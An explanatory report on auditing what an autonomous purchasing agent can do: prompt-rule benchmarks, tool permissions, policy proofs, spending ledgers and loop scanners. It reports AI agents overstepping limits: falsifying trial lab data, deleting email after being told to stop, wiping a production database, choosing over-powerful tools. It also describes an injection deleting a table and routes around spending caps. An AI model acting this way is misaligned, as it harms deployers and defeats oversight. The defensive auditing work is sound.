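*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of system-prompt rules. In each of its 40 scenarios, the system prompt gives the agent a role and ethical, legal or safety rules, and the user then sets a performance target that conflicts with those rules. In one scenario, a clinical trial needs 50 eligible patients, but only 30 in the database qualify. An agent running on the model Minimax-M2.7 declared that the other 25 patients' lab results were data errors and overwrote them.

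| Study | Where the limit stood | Models | Share of runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | System prompt, against a performance target | 12 | 0% to 62.8%, by model |
| Caldwell and colleagues | Task prompt, with no permitted route to the goal | 8 | 13% to 66%, by model |
| Zhang and colleagues | User's instruction, with a permitted route available | 4, in 24 configurations | 10.5% to 26.6%, by configuration |
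| Lee and colleagues | User's instruction, with persistence | 12 | 8.5% on average |

These rates are not comparable, and none of them estimates how often agents break limits in ordinary business use. Caldwell and colleagues gave agents security-testing tasks that they could complete only by leaving the permitted scope, and they describe their rates as an upper bound for cases where a permitted route exists. Zhang and colleagues always left a permitted route open, which is closer to the purchasing agent's ordinary work, and their agents still overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. But they based the tasks on 44 documented cases of overstepping, which were situations already known to cause trouble.

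Violation rates vary widely between models. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, while GPT-5.5 had violations in 21.2% of runs and Grok 4.20 in 62.8%. The same prompt could therefore be decent evidence of restraint with one model and almost none with another. An auditor who codes a prompt without recording which model it was used with lacks much of the information needed to judge how much restraint it indicates.

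Formal drafting seems to matter much less. Caldwell and colleagues wrote each scope both as a casual message and as a formal brief with headed lists of what was in and out of scope, and found no significant difference across the models as a whole. They could have missed a small effect with only 30 tasks, but an auditor still has little reason to rate a prompt higher for having headings.

Numerical limits seem especially easy to break. *EAIR* (2026) tested teams of agents that could pay compensation to customers under a quarterly cap of $40. Each agent could approve up to $20 itself. The teams exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 episodes, and in 47 of those, several agents had made payments that were each permitted on their own. The purchasing agent's $10,000 daily cap could fail in the same way.

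Simpler numerical rules fail too. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 was told never to recommend a product above $50 and recommended $349 headphones eight turns later. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under several constraints at once, every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the tasks. The resource limit they broke most often was the one on the number of tool calls. Newer models may count better than those tested, which included GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

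That cap also has a more basic problem, because none of the agent's four tools reports what earlier runs have spent. Without the day's total, the model could exceed the cap even while trying to follow it. For each written limit, the auditor should check whether the model has the information it needs to comply.

Limits in the prompt can also become less effective during long tasks. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports, from 4,416 trials, that models follow prohibitions less reliably as the context grows, but continue to follow instructions to do something. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that agents built on seven models failed to apply an earlier safety constraint after resuming a task, with a failure rate of 11.5% on GPT-5.5. A deployer might therefore do better with "before each order, add up today's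 spending and write down the total" than with "never exceed the limit", but would have to test that on its own agent.

### Two prohibitions that failed in use

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The agent started deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to halt it.

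The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The blog SmarterArticles suggests that the rule was lost when the software condensed Yue's much larger real inbox to fit the model's working memory. When she asked the agent about the rule, it replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it. This reply, like a model's written reasoning, is poor evidence of why the agent broke the rule.

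Yue's rule was in a message, but the second case involved standing instructions. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to its cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

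PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that the rules the agent later cited matched both Cursor's documented system prompt and the company's own project rules. However, the prohibition that HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes covers "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git tracks versions of code, and the agent deleted the database through the cloud provider's interface, so the rule's wording didn't cover the deletion, although its purpose obviously did. A careful coder would have flagged that gap beforehand, but it is far from certain that better wording would have saved the data. Credentials without the power to delete would have been much safer with either wording.

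### Do newer models follow limits better?

A deployer could argue that these are failures of older models and that each generation follows instructions better, and some evidence supports this. Claude Opus 4.7 kept to its rules under considerable pressure in all 40 of those scenarios. In the tests by Caldwell and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 broke scope in 30% of runs, compared with about 66% for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6.

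But direct comparison between generations gave mixed results. Li and colleagues ran earlier and later models from nine product families through the same scenarios. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. The two clearest changes were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. None of the five decreases was large enough to rule out chance, although violations became less severe in three of those families.

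Agents that are better at finishing tasks don't seem to overstep less either. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 configurations and found no correlation between how often agents completed the task and how often they overstepped. Giving the models more reasoning effort barely changed the overall rate of overstepping, at 19.1% against 19.3%. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, which are much more recent than those in the generational comparison but already have successors. A deployer that relies on a newer model should be able to show results for that model, preferably with its own prompt and tools.

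If those results are good, the auditor should give the written limit more weight. In the invented example, suppose that better compliance cut the share of unbounded deployments with a written limit from 60% to 30%. Finding a limit would then raise the auditor's estimate of the probability that the deployment is bounded to 76% instead of 61%. Better compliance would not help if the prompt sets an open-ended objective, because a model that follows instructions more faithfully will also follow "minimise parts cost" more faithfully.

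## What the tool permissions allow the agent to do

The tool permissions determine what the agent could do if the model did not follow the system prompt. An auditor can often reach firmer conclusions about permissions than about prompts, but has to trace each tool through several layers and then work out what all the tools allow together.

### The layers of one tool grant

There are five layers between the model's output and a purchase through the order tool. To describe the lower layers, we assume that the tool buys through the manufacturer's account on an online parts marketplace.

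| Layer | In the order tool | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Places an order with an approved supplier" | Nothing |
| Argument schema | Supplier, part, quantity and price | The form of a call, if software checks it |
| Code | Rejects any order above $2,000 | Every order placed through this tool |
| Credential | A key that works only for orders | Every program that uses the key |
| Rights of the account | Orders up to $50,000, and adding suppliers | Everyone who uses the account |

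No software enforces the tool description that the model reads. If a description refers to "approved" suppliers, that word doesn't restrict the tool unless the code checks the supplier against a list. A description can also omit part of what the code does. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give the example of a tool that writes text to a file, as described, but also sends usage data to a metrics service. An auditor could find this by comparing the description with the code, but a match doesn't show that the permission is appropriate. A description can mention handling local files without specifying which directories the tool may use, as *My Credentials, Please* (2026) points out.

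A schema can require the price to be a number or set a maximum, but these limits are enforced only if a program checks each call against the schema. *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists as a common fault that developers check the arguments users supply but not the ones the model generates.

The credential often allows far more than the code needs. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public MCP servers that connect agents to databases and sorted their operations into three classes (reading, writing and administering). In 207 servers (81.5%), the setup material requested a higher class of access than the code used. Forty-seven requested root, superuser or all privileges, though 31 of those only read and inserted records. These figures don't measure live deployments, because a careful deployer may grant less than the setup material requests,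 but they show that an auditor can't infer a credential's rights from what the tool does.

Whether the excess rights matter depends on the code. If a tool runs only fixed queries, the model can't use the extra rights through it. But many database tools accept queries that the model writes, and their code may not limit what the model can do with the credential. Ma and colleagues demonstrated this with a reporting tool that was meant only to read data but held an administrator's credential. Hostile text in the agent's context led the agent to delete a table, and the database accepted the command as valid. Their remedy blocks any command above the class the deployer assigned to the server, and adds 28 microseconds to the average query. The limit is enforced but coarse, since a server in the writing class can still change any record its credential gives it access to.

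Credentials can also give an agent access to more places than its task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The assistant needs two read-only tools, but a classic access token gives it about 40, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access.

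Models often use permissions they don't need, so a deployer can't assume that spare permissions are harmless. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that agents on many mainstream models choose powerful tools even when weaker ones would suffice. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did this in more than 30% of cases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that telling the model how powerful each tool is reduced such choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, though, this written limit mainly delayed the switch to a stronger tool until the agent had tried the standard ones.

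For the order tool, the auditor should therefore record both the $2,000 limit in the code and the $50,000 in the account. Only one check in one program enforces the lower amount, so any other program that obtains the key can spend the larger one.

### Adding up the routes

Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as the set of operations on resources that it can cause the deployment to perform, directly or through any credential or tool server in its reach. To work this out, the auditor needs two rules. Restrictions in series on one route narrow what gets through, because an action has to pass all of them. Separate routes add up, because an action needs only one of them. Together:

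effective authority = union, over all routes, of what every enforced layer on that route allows

To find the largest single purchase the agent can make, an auditor takes the smallest cap on each route to a purchase, then the largest of those caps. The order tool's code limits a purchase to $2,000 and its account limits it to $50,000, so that route allows up to $2,000. This would be the agent's limit if it had no other way to buy anything.

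But the agent can also use its email tool to write to any supplier from the company's address and order 8,000 bearings at $6 each, with an invoice to follow. The email tool doesn't check for purchases, so nothing stops this $48,000 order. A supplier who reasonably believes that the sender may buy for the company can often hold the company to the deal, and may ship the bearings before anyone notices. The $2,000 check covers only one route, so it doesn't cap the total amount the agent can commit the company to spend.

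Real deployers can easily make this mistake, because different people often set up the two tools and each looks reasonable alone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe a very similar agent in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Its deployer grants it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who takes over one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow can then modify contracts and approve payments. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, makes the general point that whoever manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all its tools.

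Two tools together can have an effect that neither has alone, so even the union of what each tool can do may understate what the agent can do. Adam and colleagues describe an agent that copies a configuration file into a new project and then publishes the project on GitHub. If the file contains a secret key, the agent publishes the key too. Auditors should therefore also check what each tool can pass to the others.

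To stop the agent from placing orders by email, the manufacturer could change the tool's code so that it sends only a standard request for a quotation, with blanks for a part number and a quantity and a statement that the message is not an order. The manufacturer could also agree with its suppliers that only marketplace orders are binding, but changing the code is safer because the agreement wouldn't cover new suppliers that the agent finds through its search tool.

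### Sound over-approximation

It is rarely possible to work out exactly what an agent could do, since this depends on every input it might receive. But an exact answer isn't necessary for a ceiling. A sound over-approximation is a set that includes everything the agent could do, and perhaps more. If R is the set of actions really within the agent's reach and S is the auditor's set, then S is sound when

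R ⊆ S

If no action in S spends more than $2,000, then no action in R does either. The auditor can establish this limit without knowing the agent's goals, because S already covers anything the model might output. The limit is the same whether the model would keep buying indefinitely, is confused or is under an attacker's control.

Unlike S, logs and tests cover only some of what the agent could do. If the largest purchase in a thousand runs was $1,900, the auditor still doesn't know whether a larger one was possible. But a single $2,400 purchase would disprove any lower ceiling, so testing is a good way to catch mistakes in S.

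This method produces false alarms. If a tool writes files to whatever location the model specifies, code analysis has to treat it as able to write anywhere, including over system settings, even if every real request would stay in one folder. Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three scenarios, each with an acceptable version and a harmful one. Code analysis alone blocked all three harmful versions, but also one of the acceptable ones. When they added small sandboxes, which check each file or network operation as it happens, the prototype handled all six versions correctly. This was a small test on one tool server, but it suggests that when code analysis gives too broad an estimate of what a tool can do, deployers can narrow it by adding an enforced limit.

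The analysis must also cover all the code. Adam and colleagues built their prototype for Rust, a programming language whose strict rules make such analysis easier, and they expect more false alarms in Python and JavaScript. Their analysis also can't examine the inside of shell commands, databases or web services, so a sound method has to assume the worst about those parts. If an auditor leaves them blank, the list will be shorter and more reassuring, but it won't prove anything.

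### Proofs about cloud access policies

Cloud services have the most mature version of this method. Their customers write access policies, which are lists of statements that allow or deny certain actions on certain resources. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, a program at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that translates such a policy into a logical formula. In simplified form:

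access = (at least one "allow" statement matches) and (no "deny" statement matches)

The user then writes a second policy as a boundary, and an automated solver looks for any request that the first policy allows and the boundary doesn't. If no such request exists, the solver proves that the first policy stays within the boundary. Otherwise it produces a counterexample.

In one example, a policy lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. The boundary lets anybody read anything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. The solver proves that the boundary allows everything the policy allows. But the boundary also allows access that the policy doesn't, such as letting strangers read the class roster. Someone skimming the boundary might notice the ban on students reading answers and miss that strangers can read the roster.

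The proof covers every possible request, including ones that nobody would think to test, and 99% of questions about real policies took under 160 milliseconds. An auditor of the purchasing agent could write a boundary that permits only reading the stock table and calling the order function, and ask whether the agent's cloud account can do anything else.

A proof about one policy can mislead when several apply. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photo store whose policy grants access to another company account as a whole. A role in that account, called Ace, has its own policy that lets it read the photos. The store's policy doesn't name Ace, so an analysis of that policy alone suggests that Ace has no access. AWS would grant it access, because the account can pass its access on. An auditor who checked the policies separately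 would therefore underestimate what an agent using that role could do.

Barnett and colleagues built a model that follows these delegations. It agreed with AWS's authorisation software in all of the approximately 1,500 test cases. The tests also revealed two unusual cases that AWS's documentation didn't fully describe, so even an auditor who had read it carefully could have got them wrong.

The same kind of proof can apply to individual tool calls. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway between an agent and its tools that blocks every call unless a rule permits it. A rule can also limit a call's arguments, for example by permitting refunds only below $500. Analysis software can compare two versions of the rules and report whether the new one permits more, which would be very useful to an auditor reviewing changes to permissions.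 In AWS's example, an engineer adds a condition to an exception in a discount rule, and the change seems to make the rule stricter but actually permits more discounts.

The proof covers only calls that go through the gateway, not tools that the agent calls directly. It also shows what a rule permits, but not whether the rule matches what was intended. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states that refunds must be "$500 or less", but its sample rule permits only amounts below $500. That error is harmless because it makes the rule stricter. An error in the other direction would permit refunds above $500, and the proof of what the rule permits would still be correct.

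Proofs also work best for numbers and names. A rule can restrict who receives the agent's emails, but it can't easily detect whether an email's text is an order. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, rules can keep a running total, such as cumulative spending, under a budget within a session. They can also use services that score content for safety or signs of an attack. A deployer could perhaps build a similar score for emails that look like orders, but the ceiling would then depend on the score's accuracy.

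### Grants that defeat the method

Some tool grants make the over-approximation so broad that it is almost useless as a ceiling:

- **A shell or a tool that runs arbitrary code.** A shell runs any command the model writes. The agent can then do whatever its account on the computer can do, which may include reading the keys of other tools. With the marketplace key, it could skip the order tool's $2,000 check and place orders of up to $50,000.
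- **An open browser.** The agent can use any website, including those where the company is already logged in. Blocking some sites is a crude remedy because, as Adam and colleagues note, reading a post and publishing one can happen on the same site.
- **The power to create credentials, edit configuration or add tools.** The agent can extend its own permissions, so a correct list of what it can do today may be far too short tomorrow.

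If an agent can extend its own permissions, the auditor can list the current ones, add any others the agent could obtain with them, and repeat until the list stops growing. If the agent can create an administrator's key, for example, the list includes everything an administrator can do. It is usually simpler to remove the agent's ability to extend its permissions, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges.

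A shell is less of a problem inside a sealed environment. If the deployer runs it on a separate machine with no network connection, keys or company data, the agent can do little beyond using up that machine's computing time. The auditor then has to check whether the environment is sealed, instead of examining the commands the model might write.

Grants like these are probably common. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned 2,562 MCP applications and found network functions in 1,438 of them and system functions, such as starting other programs, in 1,237. The counts alone don't show that the permissions are excessive, since a tool that searches for suppliers needs a network, or how much control the model has over each function. But MCP servers often run on the user's own machine with little isolation, so a flaw in one may expose everything else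 on that machine.

### When human approval is an enforced limit

If the manufacturer wants to keep an email tool that can send free text, it could add an approval gate, which holds each message until a person approves it. The gate is an enforced limit if the software that holds the message is outside the model's control. A prompt instruction to "ask the buyer before committing to a purchase" is only a written limit, even if the agent usually asks.

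The auditor should check how the approval reaches the software. If the buyer approves by replying to an email, and the agent's email tool can send from the buyer's address, the agent can approve its own message. The buyer should see the exact message and recipient, and the software should send only that version. A model's summary isn't enough, because it may leave out a detail such as an order for 8,000 bearings. If nobody answers, the message should stay unsent. Each approval should cover only one message. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can exploit an old "allow" decision that the software doesn't check again.

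A gate that meets these conditions guarantees that a person approved each email, but not that they read it. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) offers stronger evidence from a controlled study of 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Most of the rules participants wrote required the software to ask for their approval, and a person had approved most of the overreach that went ahead.

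An auditor can measure how well a gate works by adding to the normal queue 20 emails that the buyer should refuse. The deployer should write down the grounds for refusal first, since even experts often disagree about whether an action was permitted. If the buyer stops 18 of the 20, the gate is a useful control, but it doesn't cap spending. The buyer will probably do better with fewer messages to read, so the deployer could let standard quotation requests go out automatically and hold only free-text messages for the buyer to review.

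### What automated scanners find

Several programs now automate parts of a permission review. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes one with four scanners. Its code scanner traces whether text from a user or a model can reach a dangerous operation in Python code, such as running a command. The other three look for exposed passwords and keys, unsafe MCP settings such as overly broad file access, and risky system privileges.

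The evaluation of Agent Audit used 22 samples with 42 planted vulnerabilities and included two general security scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, for comparison. Recall is the share of real flaws that a scanner finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are real flaws.

| Scanner | Flaws found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 | 6 | 95.24% | 86.96% |
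| Semgrep | 10 | 0 | 23.8% | 100% |
| Bandit | 11 | 0 | 29.7% | 100% |

(Bandit's recall is out of 37 flaws instead of 42 because its published counts add up to 37.) Much of the difference in recall comes from material that general scanners weren't designed to read. Ten of the flaws were in MCP configurations, where Semgrep found none. An auditor who relies on a company's ordinary code scanner could miss most of the problems specific to agents.

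Agent Audit's own score is probably too optimistic for real deployments, since the same team wrote the scanner and the test. It also traces data only within each function, though programmers often split a task across several. If the order tool's main function passes a supplier's name to a second function, which puts it into a database command, Agent Audit doesn't follow the name into the second function.

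*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes AgentSecGraph, which adds context to each sensitive operation it finds. For example, a tool that runs a system command may use text from the model or always run the same command. AgentSecGraph looks for evidence that outside input could influence the operation, and for possible guards, such as a list of permitted commands. Across 67 repositories of agent software, it found 23,866 sensitive operations. It found evidence of such influence for 41.15% of them and signs of a guard for 12.88%.

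The other 58.85% may still be connected or guarded. The analysis is mostly local and can miss connections, so an auditor can't rule them out. The operations aren't necessarily flaws, either. Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in practice and confirmed only one as a vulnerability. Another is awaiting disclosure, and guards or conditions of use protect the remaining 20. The biggest gap for determining a capability ceiling is that AgentSecGraph recovered no explicit information about privileges in this run. It can show an auditor where the code places an order, but not whether the key it uses has a limit of $2,000 or $50,000.

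Running an agent's tools can reveal some risks that reading their code misses. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested a scanner on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Its code analysis flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it couldn't analyse that language. Running the servers in a sandbox flagged all nine. However, five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score despite having different flaws. The test also included no safe servers, so it doesn't measure how often the method would raise a false alarm.

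All of these scanners look for security flaws and don't check whether an agent's goals are bounded. An email tool that sends whatever the model writes may have no security flaw, since it is designed to do that. An agent with an open-ended task and no spending limit can therefore get a clean scan.

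## Spending limits and stopping conditions

The order tool rejects any order above $2,000, but the agent's total spending also depends on how many orders it can place. Agent code usually has several limits on repetition, time and cost. Developers mostly add these to catch bugs and control the model bill, so an auditor can't assume the limits restrict purchases.

### What the limits count

For each limit, an auditor should find out what it counts, when the count resets, what happens when the agent reaches it and who can change it. The table shows common answers, which vary between products. A token is a short piece of text and the unit in which model providers usually bill. A thread is a saved conversation that several runs can continue.

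| Limit | What it counts | When it resets | When the agent reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | Model replies, with the tool calls in each | Every run | The run ends, often with an error |
| Recursion | Steps of the framework's scheduler | Every run | The run ends with an error |
| Retries | Failed attempts at one operation | Every operation | The operation fails |
| Tool calls | Calls to one tool or to all of them | Every run, or never within a thread | The software blocks the call or ends the run |
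| Time | Seconds since a call or run began | Every call or run | The call or run ends |
| Tokens | Text in one reply or one run | Every reply or run | The reply or run ends |
| Model budget | The cost of using the model | Every session or month | The agent pauses |
| Purchases | Money charged to a card or account | Every day or month | The payment company declines the purchase |

Usually, the developer who writes the code that starts a run can change the first six limits, and an account administrator can change the last two.

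Limits with similar names can count different things. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a software kit for building agents, counts a model reply as one turn even if it contains several tool calls. LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, has a recursion limit. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a question on LangChain's forum, nirgi reported a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without reaching a recursion limit of 50. A reply explained that the limit counts scheduler steps, and that a batch of parallel tool calls takes only one step. By that count, the run had used about 35 steps.

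Limits also reset at different times. When an agent built with Anthropic's kit reaches its turn cap with a new message waiting, the turn count restarts for that message, but the total money spent carries over. LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* can count model calls per run or across all runs in a thread. Counting across the thread is much stricter for an agent that starts every hour, but only if every run uses the same thread.

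An agent doesn't always stop when it reaches a limit. LangChain's cap on tool calls can end the run, but by default it blocks the extra calls and lets the model continue. If the manufacturer capped the order tool at five calls a run, the model could use its remaining turns to try to buy another way.

The limit in a settings file may also differ from the one in force. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the code that starts a run sets its turn cap, so two programs can start the same agent with different caps. LangChain's help page on recursion errors shows how to pass a limit of 1,000 when starting a complex graph. The auditor therefore has to find every line of code that starts the agent and check the limit there.

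Retry limits multiply when one is nested inside another. If the order tool tries each request up to three times, and the scaffold code calls the tool up to three times, the marketplace may receive nine requests. If every request succeeded and only the confirmations were lost, the manufacturer could buy the same parts nine times.

Retries also cause trouble in practice. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets and 47 related entries, such as requests for a missing budget feature. Retry loops were the largest category, with 27 of the 110 entries, although two people who categorized the entries independently agreed only moderately. In the most severe case, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Khan searched for such failures, so the catalogue shows that they recur across many projects but not how common they are.

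### Budgets for using the model

A setting called "budget" often doesn't limit what the agent buys. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide from Anthropic, demonstrates a cap on the cost of the tokens an agent uses in one session. In the demonstration, an agent researching a market has a cap of 10 cents. The software paused it after 11 tool calls, when it had spent 12 cents. The agent exceeded its cap because the software checks the total only between requests to the model.

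If those 11 calls had been orders placed by the purchasing agent, they could have cost the manufacturer $22,000. The session budget would still have worked as designed, because it counts only token costs. An auditor who sees a 10-cent budget in the settings should therefore trace which charges count toward it.

Some provider budgets also stop spending only after a delay. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* warns that project spending caps for its Gemini models have a delay of about 10 minutes, and that users pay for any overage in that time. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a monthly cap that covers one service in one project. If an administrator lifts the cap after it has stopped the service, it won't trigger again that month unless somebody raises the amount. An auditor who checks the cap's amount but not its status could miss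 that it is inactive for the rest of the month.

### What the purchasing agent could spend

The most the agent can spend in a day through the order tool is:

daily ceiling = runs per day × turns per run × orders per turn × largest order

If the model places one order per turn, a run of 40 turns at $2,000 an order can spend $80,000. The scheduler starts 24 runs a day, so the daily total can reach $1.92 million, 192 times the $10,000 limit in the system prompt.

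The enforced limits allow the agent to spend up to $1.92 million. It may spend much less, since a model that follows its prompt may need only a few orders.

Even $1.92 million understates the possible daily total if the model can place several orders in one turn. With five orders a turn, the total could reach $9.6 million. The purchasing agent's code has no cap on orders per turn, so the turn cap and the per-order cap don't limit the daily total. Running the orders one at a time doesn't help, because Anthropic's kit runs state-changing tools in sequence but still counts all the calls in one reply as a single turn.

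The maximum length of a reply would technically limit the number of orders per turn. If a reply could hold 32,000 tokens and each order took 100, the model could place 320 orders in a turn, and the daily ceiling would be about $614 million. The manufacturer's account or the marketplace's stock would run out long before spending reached that amount. The scaffold code could restore the $1.92 million ceiling by carrying out only the first order in each reply and rejecting the others.

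### A ledger in the order tool

The manufacturer can enforce the $10,000 limit by adding a ledger to the order tool. The ledger records what the agent has spent that day, and the tool rejects any order that would take the total above $10,000. This restores the limit on orders placed through the tool, however many turns or parallel calls the agent makes. It doesn't cover orders that the agent places by email.

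The auditor should check where the software stores the total spent. If the total is stored in a single run's memory, it resets every hour, and 24 runs could spend $240,000 a day. It has to be in a database that all runs share and the agent can't edit.

The tool also has to check the total and reserve the money in one step. Suppose the agent has spent $9,000 and places two $1,000 orders at the same moment. If the tool reads the total for both orders before updating it for either, each appears to fit within the limit, and the day's spending reaches $11,000. Khan tested this kind of fault with several agents sharing one budget for model use. The version without a lock exceeded the budget in all 30 trials, while a counter that locked the total during each update never did. Every ledger is worth testing for this fault, because it doesn't show up when orders arrive one at a time.

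A purchase ledger is easier to make exact than a model budget. The price of a model call depends on the length of the reply, so a strict budget has to reserve an estimated amount before the call. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost. The price of an order is available before the order tool sends it, although shipping and later charges may still need an allowance.

If a $10,000 daily limit resets at midnight, the agent can spend $10,000 in the run that starts at 11 p.m. and another $10,000 an hour later. Checking each order against the total spent in the previous 24 hours would prevent this.

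The ledger is in the order tool's code, so another program that obtained the marketplace key could place orders without checking it. The manufacturer could add a second limit on the payments themselves. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes giving agents payment cards with limits on each purchase and on total spending over a period. Stripe declines any purchase that breaks these limits, so they hold even if the agent bypasses the order tool, as long as it pays with the card.

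A card limit still needs the same checks. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* says that date-based periods start at midnight UTC (the overview for agents calls the period "rolling"), that the running total can lag by up to 30 seconds, and that later fees can push spending over the limit. A limit on one card won't be enough if the agent can create more cards, which Stripe lets some customers' agents do. A limit on the cardholder covers all of that holder's cards. The customer can loosen or remove the limits at any time, so the auditor should also confirm that the agent's own credentials don't let it change them.

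With a working ledger, the agent can spend at most $10,000 a day through the order tool. It can still spend $3.65 million in a year, because nothing limits how many days it operates.

### Finding loops without an effective bound

The purchasing agent has one loop, capped at 40 turns. Larger agents may have nested loops, and a cap on one may not limit another. A feedback path is a route through the code by which one step's output triggers another round of model or tool calls. An effective bound is a limit that covers the whole feedback path and works even if the model doesn't stop on its own.

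Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a program called IAL-Scan that looks for feedback paths without an effective bound. (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop".) It analyses Python code without running the agent, in five main steps:

1. It extracts facts from the code, including loops, model calls, tool calls, exits and limits. It also has models of eight agent frameworks, because a framework may call a tool that the deployer's code only registers.
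2. It builds a dependence graph, in which the nodes are items such as loops and model calls, and the links show how one leads to another.
3. It finds cycles in the graph. It keeps those that a run can reach and that repeat costly operations or add to saved data, and discards ordinary ones such as reading through the pages of a list.
4. It identifies what controls whether each cycle continues. This may be a fixed rule, the model's output, a tool's result, an error, or the state of an outside system.
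5. It checks whether a limit covers the cycle.

A language model then reviews ambiguous cases and filters out probable false alarms.

In the last of the five steps, IAL-Scan gives each cycle one of eight bound statuses. The examples below illustrate them using the purchasing agent.

| Status | Covered? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Yes | The code stops the loop after 40 turns |
| Framework default | Yes | The deployer sets no cap, but the framework has its own |
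| Configuration-dependent | Yes | The code reads the cap from a settings file |
| Missing | No | The loop has no cap |
| Weak | No | The loop ends only when the model reports that it has finished |
| Disabled | No | Somebody has set the cap to "none" |
| Ineffective | No | The cap applies to a different loop |
| Bypassed | No | An error handler restarts the loop without checking the cap |

An auditor should treat the configuration-dependent status more cautiously than IAL-Scan does, because the settings file might set a cap of a million turns. Even a verified bound can be much too high for the deployer. The purchasing agent's 40-turn cap covers its loop, so the loop could pass this check even though a single run can spend $80,000.

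Developers can easily add an ineffective bound by capping an inner loop and leaving the outer one uncapped. Suppose the manufacturer adds code that checks the stock after each run and restarts the agent if any part is still below its reorder level. Each run ends after 40 turns, but the next run gets another 40. If a part is out of production, the check never passes and the agent never stops. Capping the outer loop at three runs would limit the total to 120 turns, or $240,000 at one order a turn.

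Hou and colleagues found a similar gap in an AI virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes as a blueprint, a sample application for other developers to build on. Its code sends the conversation to a model in a loop that ends only when the reply contains a tool call or usable text. If the reply is empty, the code adds a request for "a real output" to the conversation and tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts. If the replies kept coming back empty, the loop would continue, and the conversation would grow longer and more expensive each time.

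A cap outside this loop might not help. If a framework's scheduler treats the whole function as one step, its recursion limit won't count the retries inside it. The simplest fix is to count the empty replies and end the loop after a few.

### How reliable the loop scanner is

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public repositories of agent software. The five steps produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model cut these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed each report by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The most common kinds were retries without a cap (17), repeated tool calls without a cap (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14). The reviewers confirmed a failure if they found no strong bound in the code, so a confirmed failure could run indefinitely but may never have done so.

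The team compared IAL-Scan with two ways of using a language model directly. A coding agent that could explore each project found 50 of the 68 failures, and a model that read the files one by one found 23. Both raised more alerts than IAL-Scan (140 and 183). The comparison favours IAL-Scan because it had found all 68 failures on the list. The researchers also limited the time per project for all the methods, and the file-by-file model read only about a quarter of the Python files in full. Still, an auditor who simply asks a chatbot to look for endless loops will probably miss many of them.

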